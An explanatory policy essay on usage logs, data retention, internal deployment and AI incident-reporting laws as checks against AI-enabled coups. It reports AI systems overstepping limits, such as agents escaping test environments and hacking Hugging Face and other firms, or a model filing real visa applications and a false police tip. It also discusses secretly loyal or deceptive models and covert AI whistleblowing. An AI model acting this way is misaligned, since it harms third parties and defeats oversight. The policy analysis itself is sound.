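# Mandatory transparency about how people and institutions direct highly capable AI

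## What records show about who directs an AI system

Most AI transparency rules cover how a company trained a system, what the system can do and how it behaved in tests. Newer proposals cover the people who give the system its instructions, and would require AI companies, large customers and perhaps governments to keep records of who uses the most capable models and for what, and to show some of those records to an outsider. The usual word for a person or institution whose instructions an AI system carries out is *principal*, a term from law and economics.

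Much safety research tries to make AI systems do what their principals want, but even complete success would not stop people from using those systems to do harm. An obedient model that drafts discharge letters for a hospital will also draft ransom notes for an extortion gang. An inspector who examined only the model could not tell these uses apart, and would have to ask who was giving the orders. Human subordinates might refuse orders or talk to a journalist, and the loss of that check is one reason some writers worry about coups carried out with AI.

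Some AI models are built to comply with any request, unlike models on general sale, which refuse some. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) often use these "helpful-only" versions in their own research.

### The path of one request

Suppose a police officer asks a case-management program to compile profiles of everyone who organised a recent protest. A software company sells the program, which runs on a frontier developer's model in a cloud company's data centre.

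The officer knows everything about the request, including what was never recorded on a computer. The chief of police may have ordered the profiles over the phone, for example, and nobody further along the path will have a record of that call. They will have an account name, which is weaker evidence of a principal than it looks because colleagues share passwords and criminals steal them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse of its Claude models through stolen business credentials, which the company finds hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

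The next group is the intermediaries, the firms and offices between the model's provider and the person giving the instructions. In this case they are the police department and the software company, and either may be able to see the officer's name next to the full request and the answer. Employers often have the fullest record. According to ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's business terms of May 2026 let an employer's administrators view, export and delete any conversation in their workspace. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists six years as the default retention period for transcripts of sessions that staff run on their own machines in tools such as Claude Code. An employer's records are a good source on a rogue employee but a poor one on the employer, who can delete them.

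When a police officer uses an AI model through a software company's product, the model's provider receives the full text of the request because the model has to process it. But the request arrives under the software company's account, so the provider may not know that an officer wrote it. Anthropic lets business customers send it profiles of their own customers. These profiles contain no prompts or answers, and they stay on file until the business deletes them. An investigator would probably need the text from the provider and the user's identity from the software company.

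What a compute provider, a company that rents out the chips on which AI models run, can see depends on what it sells. If it only rents machines to the developer, it needs to know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but has no business need for the text of requests. Some cloud companies also sell the model as their own service, as Amazon does with Claude on its Bedrock platform and Google does on its self-managed version. Anthropic then treats the cloud company as the processor of the data, and whatever the service retains stays in the cloud company's environment. A regulator seeking the officer's prompt would therefore need to ask the cloud company rather than Anthropic.

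A request ends up at a chip, which processes numbers and has no record of names. But traces of the request can remain on the machine that holds the chip. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may store encrypted intermediate results of its models' calculations there so that a later request with the same beginning runs faster. It deletes them within 24 hours.

### How long providers keep prompts and answers

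The large providers publish how long they retain data. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini* give the periods for consumers. Businesses mostly connect their software to a model through an API, a programming interface. OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring* give the periods for them.

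| Company | Service | How long prompts and answers normally stay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Google | Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse, on most functions |
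| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days |

Companies can keep some chats for longer than the usual periods in the table. When Anthropic's classifiers (smaller programs that label text as harmful or harmless) flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If a consumer lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for five years. Google (2025) kept conversations that a human reviewer had read for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original; Terms.Law gives the same figure in a 2026 guide. OpenAI also had to explain to its users how a court order in its dispute with the New York Times affected the normal deletion of their chats.

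Thirty days is short for an investigation. If the protest profiles come to light a year later, the provider's copy will normally be gone, unless a classifier flagged the request or the service stored the conversation for the customer. For API traffic, which records survive therefore depends largely on what the classifier flags, and a request for a list of names and addresses may look too ordinary to flag.

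The record is also thinner for large organisations than for private individuals, which should bother anyone worried about power. In 2025 Google Cloud logged prompts for abuse monitoring only for customers without an invoiced billing account, and invoiced billing is typical of large organisations. Even the customers it logged could apply to opt out. Private individuals on consumer plans have no such option, and they leave the longest record of anyone.

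### Zero data retention

The widest of these exemptions is zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only to customers they approve. It never covered consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Under "zero data retention", the provider discards prompts and answers once it has returned a response, but it still keeps some records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if those flag a session, it may hold the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. Some functions aren't covered at all. For example, Anthropic's hosted agents, which carry out long tasks on its servers, store their transcripts until the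 customer deletes them.

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required business customers with zero retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its strongest models, the Mythos class, on any cloud platform. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each might pass as an oddity, so a monitor has to compare them to detect the attack. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as after a flag, and every access was logged in a record they could not alter.

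Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept, and both companies looked for a way to monitor without holding the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August. Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which reached public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The two systems work similarly. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. The provider's software (or the cloud company's, on some platforms) reads them there and raises an alert if it finds a pattern of concern across many requests. No employee of the provider sees the text.

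OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems differ in who gets the alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can act on it, for instance by restricting the customer. Anthropic says its alerts go directly to the customer, whose security team then investigates. This works for a bank with a stolen password or a dishonest trader, but it works poorly in the police example, because if the chief ordered the profiles, the alert goes to the chief's own department. Both companies designed these systems to protect customers from intruders, dishonest staff and runaway agents, and to protect the provider's models from abuse. Neither system lets a public authority see what a powerful customer is doing, but neither was designed to. A law that requires logs would have to address the fact that some of the most important customers now hold the only copy.

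Providers sometimes make access conditional on keeping records. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic requires data retention from customers who join its program for wider cybersecurity access, although those with an exemption for its top models can keep zero data retention for internal use.

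### An unreleased model inside a frontier developer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. When an engineer at a frontier developer gives such a system a task, the user, the intermediary and the provider all belong to one firm. If the firm rents its chips, the compute provider sees a slight increase in an already enormous bill.

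The engineer can also do more than the police officer could. Outside customers have limited permissions and use a model through an interface that meters and logs their activity. Kwon and Casper describe staff who can sometimes rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour or connect it to other systems. They also describe internal models that can launch training runs and write experimental code. An employee with those permissions could direct the system toward a harmful goal, either deliberately or through a careless prompt.

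The developer may well log all this thoroughly, but nobody outside the company can tell. The retention periods above apply to users and customers, not to an engineer using the company's own unreleased model. Outsiders can complain about, report on and study a released model whether or not its developer cooperates, but they cannot observe an internal one. Kwon and Casper argue that, apart from what some recent laws require developers to report, information comes out only when the company chooses to release it. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but they acknowledge that no public evidence exists either way.

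That gap is a serious problem if internal use is as important as Stix and colleagues expect. They expect this because the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. If those systems speed up AI research, a company could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed.

### What the proposals ask for

Proposals to make direction visible ask for four kinds of information, which are easy to run together because people call all of them "transparency".

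A *usage log* is a stored record of requests to an AI system and what the system did, with or without the content of either. Many such logs already exist, so the debate is mostly about how long to keep them and who may read them. A *report of a high-stakes deployment* is a statement that an organisation is using a model where misuse could do grave harm or shift power, as in military work or AI research. It can be a page long and reveal no individual request, but its reliability depends on the honesty of whoever writes it.

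*Compute and identity records* show who rented chips, how many they rented, and whether the seller confirmed their identity through a know-your-customer check, like those banks make before opening an account. They can reveal that an unknown client has enough chips to train or run a very large model, but not the client's purpose. *Auditor access* is the right of an outside examiner to search the logs, question staff and test whether a company's reports are true.

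Any of these records can include content or only metadata. Content is what the officer typed and what the model answered. Metadata is everything else about the request, such as the account, the time and the amount of computing used. OpenAI's contracts make a similar distinction between "customer content" and "system data" such as account details, billing and usage statistics. But OpenAI also counts a classifier's verdict on a prompt as metadata, and a verdict of "offensive hacking, severe" reveals most of what an investigator would want to know and a customer would want to hide.

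Publishing records is very different from disclosing them to a regulator or auditor, and a person can favour one while strongly opposing the other. Stix and colleagues recommend what they call targeted transparency, in which a developer shares facts about its internal systems only with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. Under such rules, the public might see the officer's request only as part of a yearly count of police searches, while an auditor with the right authority could read the names on the list.

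## The case for letting independent bodies see who uses powerful AI and for what

The most ambitious argument for showing these records to outsiders is about preventing coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They are concerned with AI that beats the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They thought the models of April 2025 were too weak to help much with a coup, but wanted safeguards in place before stronger ones arrived.

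### Why rulers have needed helpers

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to turn up, civil servants to process the paperwork, and workers to keep the economy running. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly notes that dictators need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. Any of these people can refuse to help or reveal what the dictator is planning.

AI that obeyed one person would remove that person's need for human soldiers and staff. A head of state might press for military robots that follow presidential orders even when the orders are illegal. The chief executive of an AI company might replace its engineers with AI systems and instruct them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until one of them controlled an army's drones. Forethought judged that planting such a loyalty in a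 prominent model in 2025 would have taken so much technical work that somebody would have noticed, but once AI systems do that work, there may be no colleagues left to notice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that many of those means consist of people refusing to cooperate, and a strike achieves little against a government that can replace the strikers with machines.

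Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed very few soldiers. Sixty deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A group that small can win only if the rest of the army stays out of it, so plotters try to make their success look inevitable. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. Bystanders may therefore matter most. If so, early knowledge of a plot is very valuable, because it gives them a chance to organise before the plotters look like winners.

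### Records as witnesses

A chief executive who wants an AI workforce to plant a hidden loyalty must instruct it to do so, and a log the executive cannot edit would record that instruction. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to log internal use and review the logs for attempts to tamper with models or get around security. It also suggests that staff should be able to use models that lack safeguards only through interfaces that record what they do or with several people's permission. These controls would have to work even against the company's most senior people, whom Forethought considers the most likely culprits.

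Testing the finished model is a weaker check. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not.

A log that only the chief executive can open is useless as a witness, so Forethought also wants AI companies to disclose five kinds of information:

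- what their AI systems can do, including systems they have not released
- who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power
- their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave
- the safeguards they have against misuse
- their assessments of the risks

The second item bears most directly on who directs AI, because senior people can steer computing power toward their own projects. A colleague or an inspector could then question a large allocation to a project that nobody can describe. Specifications can reveal whether a model would obey the boss or the law when the two conflict.

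The reports would go to the company's own staff, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies. The public would get a redacted version. Several recipients are better than one because Forethought's main suspects are the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. A report sent only to the company's board or the president's office might go to the person it was about.

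Disclosure could also deter people. An executive who expects the opposition party to learn how much computing a private project uses has a reason not to start it. Deterrence seems likely enough, but Forethought infers it from incentives and does not measure how strong the effect would be.

### AI systems that raise the alarm

Forethought goes further and proposes that AI systems should alert independent parties when someone asks them to help with a coup. The AI would then report the plot, as a human subordinate might have.

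*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a 2026 essay about AI systems that work inside AI companies, develops the idea more fully. It describes an agent that, while speeding up a training process, finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. The agent traces the change to its own user, who has also switched off the alerts, and reports the evidence without telling the user. Once AI does most of the research, human employees may be too far from the daily work to notice such things, and they risk their careers if they speak up.

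The essay acknowledges several risks. AI systems often lack context, so they might overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Malicious staff could plant evidence to damage a colleague, and the company could secretly sabotage the reporting channel. An AI that investigates its user also needs somewhere to keep notes that the user cannot read, and a badly behaved AI could use the same space to scheme. Companies have little reason to adopt a system that may report on them, so the essay suggests that regulation might be needed. Anthropic treated such behaviour in its Claude Opus 4.7 model as an unintended fault, and advised customers against combining powerful tools with information that looks like evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

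Developers have been more willing to train models to refuse than to let independent bodies see how they are used. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also favours training government systems to follow the law rather than just instructions. Refusal is valuable because it stops the act as well as exposing it. But whoever controls the training can make a version that never refuses, as developers already do with the helpful-only models they use in research, and a record of use may be the only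 remaining check on such models.

### Controls inside AI companies

Stix and colleagues fear that a similar seizure of power could start with a company's unreleased systems. The company's lead might come from better software rather than more chips, so outsiders who watch for new data centres would see nothing unusual. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin using it for their own ends, which they may not have planned to do. They leave none of the paper trail that human go-betweens would.

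The remedy Stix and colleagues suggest starts with an internal usage policy that sets out which employees may use a new model and for what. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. Before staff could use a model, a team inside the company would test it and report to a separate board, which would decide whether to allow internal use and on what terms. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions and call in outside experts. Software would flag odd patterns of use and lock out anyone who broke the rules. They also suggest borrowing from the controls on nuclear weapons that require two people to act together.

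Supporters of such rules point to precedents in industries where US law applies long before a product goes on sale. A laboratory needs a certificate from the federal health department before it may possess ebolavirus, and must submit security, biosafety and emergency plans to get one. A chemical company that wants to try out a new substance on a few customers must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial is safe, and state the most it will make and the largest number of people who will receive it. Testing an unregistered pesticide requires a permit from the same agency.

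These precedents support only part of the case. They establish that a government can regulate what a company does before it sells anything, and can demand to know who handles a dangerous material. But none of the rules that Stix and colleagues describe gives officials a running record of what each scientist does, as a usage log would for each user of an AI model. The rules were also written to deal with hazards to health and the environment, not to catch a company's own chief executive plotting against the state.

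The targeted transparency that Stix and colleagues favour would also reach fewer people than Forethought's reports. Outside the company, only selected government agencies would be sure to see the details. The public would get little more than an outline of the safety procedures, partly because publishing more might speed up the race between developers. This works if the danger comes from a company, but an agency that answers to the president is a poor place to send evidence of a danger that comes from the president. In that case, Forethought's insistence on including legislators from every major party looks wiser.

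### Whether a determined leader could stop the reports

Anyone strong enough to seize power may be able to stop the reports before doing so. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board is only as effective as its authority allows, and cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that they would still help, first because many people who might seize power are opportunists. It imagines a leader who has no thought of a coup until an unrestricted and extremely capable AI adviser points out that a coup would best serve the leader's aims, and supplies a plan with plausible deniability. A leader who never gets private use of such an adviser may never consider a coup. This is the most convincing of Forethought's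 replies, because the safeguards would only have to work against people who did not set out to seize power. However, nobody knows how many would-be autocrats are opportunists.

The second reason is that removing a safeguard causes trouble for whoever does it. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone, and officials who have been receiving reports will object when the reports stop. A chief executive who wants to switch off logging needs an excuse, which is harder to find if the logging is cheap and does not slow anyone's work. If a company has to report every month, legislators will also notice a missing report, even if they never learn what was in it.

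Forethought's third proposal is to spread authority so that no single person can give the order. Different teams would control different stages of AI development, and several people would have to approve high-stakes decisions. If a country merged its AI companies into one national project, the legislature might have to approve appointments to the project's top posts.

All of this depends on powerful people wanting to restrain each other. Forethought hopes they will, because none of them can be sure who will end up able to seize power. In an online discussion of its report, *AI-enabled coups*, one reader predicted more cynically that leaders who take the danger seriously will install their own allies to supervise AI companies, so that any coup at least comes from their side. Another replied that only one small group can win that contest, so almost everyone who enters it will lose. That argument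 should persuade most legislators, but it is less likely to persuade a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company, whose odds are much better than average.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, under a program called Project Glasswing. *The Coup That Arrived Early* argues that the program is an example of the exclusive access that Forethought warned about, however good the intentions. But Forethought had also recommended giving hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitored how they used them. On that view, restricting the model was reasonable, and the remaining question is whether anyone independent can check what Anthropic and its partners do with it.

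### Knowing about a plot and being able to stop it

A soldier who learns of a coup can expose it and refuse to take part. An AI usage log can only help expose the coup, and someone still has to stop it.

Governments can take a long time to act on what they learn about a company. Forethought notes that complex antitrust cases often take years, that new laws can too, and that a company can block a political decision more easily than its opponents can push one through. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to win over the public. It mentions one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Legislators might therefore receive an alarming report and still fail to act on it. Stix and colleagues add that a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than any human regulator could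 investigate them.

Logs of AI use are most useful against plans that take many steps, although reviewers may have to compare many sessions to tell coup planning from lobbying. They are much less useful against a single order to a robot army, which could do its damage before anyone read the logs. For this reason, Forethought says militaries should not deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust than those of 2025. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest early on, when a plot consists of odd instructions and unexplained computing time and a court or legislature can still intervene.

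Forethought proposes other safeguards alongside disclosure. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, so that no one company's systems could take over all the forces. Auditors, company staff and representatives of all political parties would have access to AI that is good at strategy. A legislator with a capable AI adviser would be more likely to understand a technical report and decide how to respond.

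### What the safeguards would cost

Forethought admits that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make the rules harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeker to scrap. It also expects executives to demand unmonitored access because, they will say, it makes them more productive or reduces their legal liability. Either reason could be sincere. A full record of what a chief executive asked an AI adviser about a merger or a staff dispute would be very useful to an opposing lawyer, so an honest executive might not want one to exist.

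Stix and colleagues suggest that a government could offer companies secure energy supplies, protection for data centres or faster permits in return for information about their internal systems. Companies might well accept, since some have already asked for such help. But the executive branch would probably control most of those rewards, so a president could withdraw them from a company that showed its records to the opposition.

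## The case for reports by developers, and what the law now requires

Forethought wants outsiders to learn who is using powerful AI and for what. A more modest proposal is for developers to report the risks they find and the accidents they have, and for officials to check the reports. Legislators have found this much easier to accept, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some version of it law.

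*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), by a group that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the case for requiring reports from developers. AI changes so fast that a strict rule written today could lock in a bad policy, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports produce evidence in the meantime. Frontier developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true and whether the precautions work.

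Such reports raise fewer privacy objections than usage logs because they need not reveal any customer's prompts. But lawmakers have found it easier to require reports than to require checks on them. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026 and found no independent verification mechanism in California's or New York's. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to get better at assessing models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

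### Federal reporting from 2023 to 2025

The first American reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. No known model had needed that many at the time. Companies had to describe the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

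In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to set a regular schedule for the reports. Each quarter, a company that planned such a training run within the next six months would have to tell the bureau and then answer its questions. The bureau never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Although the federal order is no longer in force, California and New York use its threshold and define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), and a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027. Both states also address the risk from a company's use of its own models, which the federal order had not emphasised.

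### Regular reports on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The office must provide a confidential channel for these summaries, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database.

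The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and contains almost the same duty. The summaries will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Developers must send them every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule they propose. Within the office, only authorized staff may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's freedom-of-information law. The office may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general.

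New York also requires large developers to register, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Kwon and Casper note that California has no register, so its officials have no simple way to identify the companies the law covers. New York's register will list developers but not the systems they run internally.

From 2028, the New York office must also report every year to the governor and to the leaders of both parties in the legislature. Forethought's plan would also inform all major parties, but the only information about companies that New York's report must contain is anonymised, aggregated data on incidents. The law doesn't entitle legislators to see the summaries of internal use.

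Both states leave a lot to the company, which must summarise "any" assessment it makes but also writes the safety framework that determines when it makes one. New York requires that framework to explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those risks before using a model "extensively" internally. According to Kwon and Casper, neither state defines "extensively" or says which changes to an internal model call for a new disclosure between reports. That matters because staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, while a model on sale has to stay fairly stable for its customers.

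Three months is also a long time in this industry. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A period that long can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

The European Union comes closest to asking developers how their models are used. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code covers the report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office about each of its most powerful models. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, the full report is due when the developer puts the model on the market, so the AI Office may never receive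 one for a model that stays inside the company. For such a model, Kwon and Casper say, the main document is the company's general safety framework, which is much less detailed.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Like New York's law, it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

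### Incidents that fall below the threshold

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't wait until it finishes an internal investigation to report.

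The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. New York's law covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
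- A model deceives its developer in order to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois use essentially the same definition, which sets a very high threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met the standard.

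Companies have often been slow to report incidents when they had no clear duty to do so. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. GovAI credits independent researchers, government evaluators, the hacked companies and voluntary disclosures by AI firms with bringing such cases to light. The reporting laws seem to have contributed very little.

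The EU has gone furthest in enforcing its rules. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

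New York's attorney general will be able to sue a large developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest developer that New York counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine. Nobody outside government can sue under New York's law.

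The ban on misleading statements may be the most useful of these provisions, because a company could be sued over a misleading quarterly summary. But the ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the attorney general would still need some way to find out that a statement was false.

### The White House accord and the visa applications

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump has called it "morally binding". Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

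The task force's first case came in early October. Anthropic had told a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

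Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and itself reported them to the government about two weeks later. By then, the first application was about five months old. Anthropic seems to have acted fairly quickly once it knew, but the longer delay came before anyone at the company noticed. A 72-hour limit that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay.

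The task force replied on October 9 that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full. The demand was far broader than the state laws because it covered incidents that injured no one. But the statement cited no statute that created the duty and did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

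The steps that followed were milder than the statement. On October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling its approach (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force assigned Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models, which Hoefer also describes as voluntary.

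On November 12, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for incident reports, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's site, says the task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report voluntarily. Reuters' narrower account, which mentions legal relief only for infrastructure providers, is safer to rely on because it draws on the administration's statement. On either account, the administration was still working on standards for the reports a month after calling them compulsory.

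### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give the federal demand some legal force. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would have to send this official a summary of the risks from its internal use at least every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule. This would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with modest sales and a huge research budget would therefore be covered by the bill but not by New York's requirement for regular reports. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers.

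Like New York's law, the bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it defines incidents more broadly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a company that failed to report an incident for a month could owe about $30 million.

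State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, including the summaries of internal use, and could sue companies that broke the rules. This may be the bill's most valuable feature for anyone who worries about concentrated power. Most states elect their attorneys general, and some attorneys general will nearly always belong to the party that opposes the president. If a president ignored an alarming report, or told the Commerce Department to ignore it, an attorney general from the other party might also have read it.

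The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Risks and orders

Nearly all of these rules cover what a model might do, or has done, against its developer's wishes. The visa case fit them well because nobody had told the model to file real applications. If an employee had instead ordered it to file 20 false ones, the model would have been working as directed. The company might well have treated the matter as one employee's misconduct and seen nothing to report about the model.

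New York's definition of catastrophic risk rests on the same assumption. The 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage must come from a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The list does not include seizing power. If an executive closely supervises a model while it hacks the electricity grid, the attack also appears to fall outside the definition, because the model is overseen and under control. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would partly close this gap by adding help with cyber weapons. Both texts also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

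The chief executive in Forethought's example, who has a secretly loyal model, could also escape notice. Officials in California and New York would keep receiving the company's summary of its own risk assessment, which the chief executive could edit. A secretly loyal model might count as one that deceives its developer, but somebody would have to discover the loyalty before anyone could report it. An engineer who discovered it would have some whistleblower protection in California but, according to Kwon and Casper, none under New York's law. The quarterly summaries would not reveal the police officer's request to a model for profiles of protesters either, because they cover only catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models.

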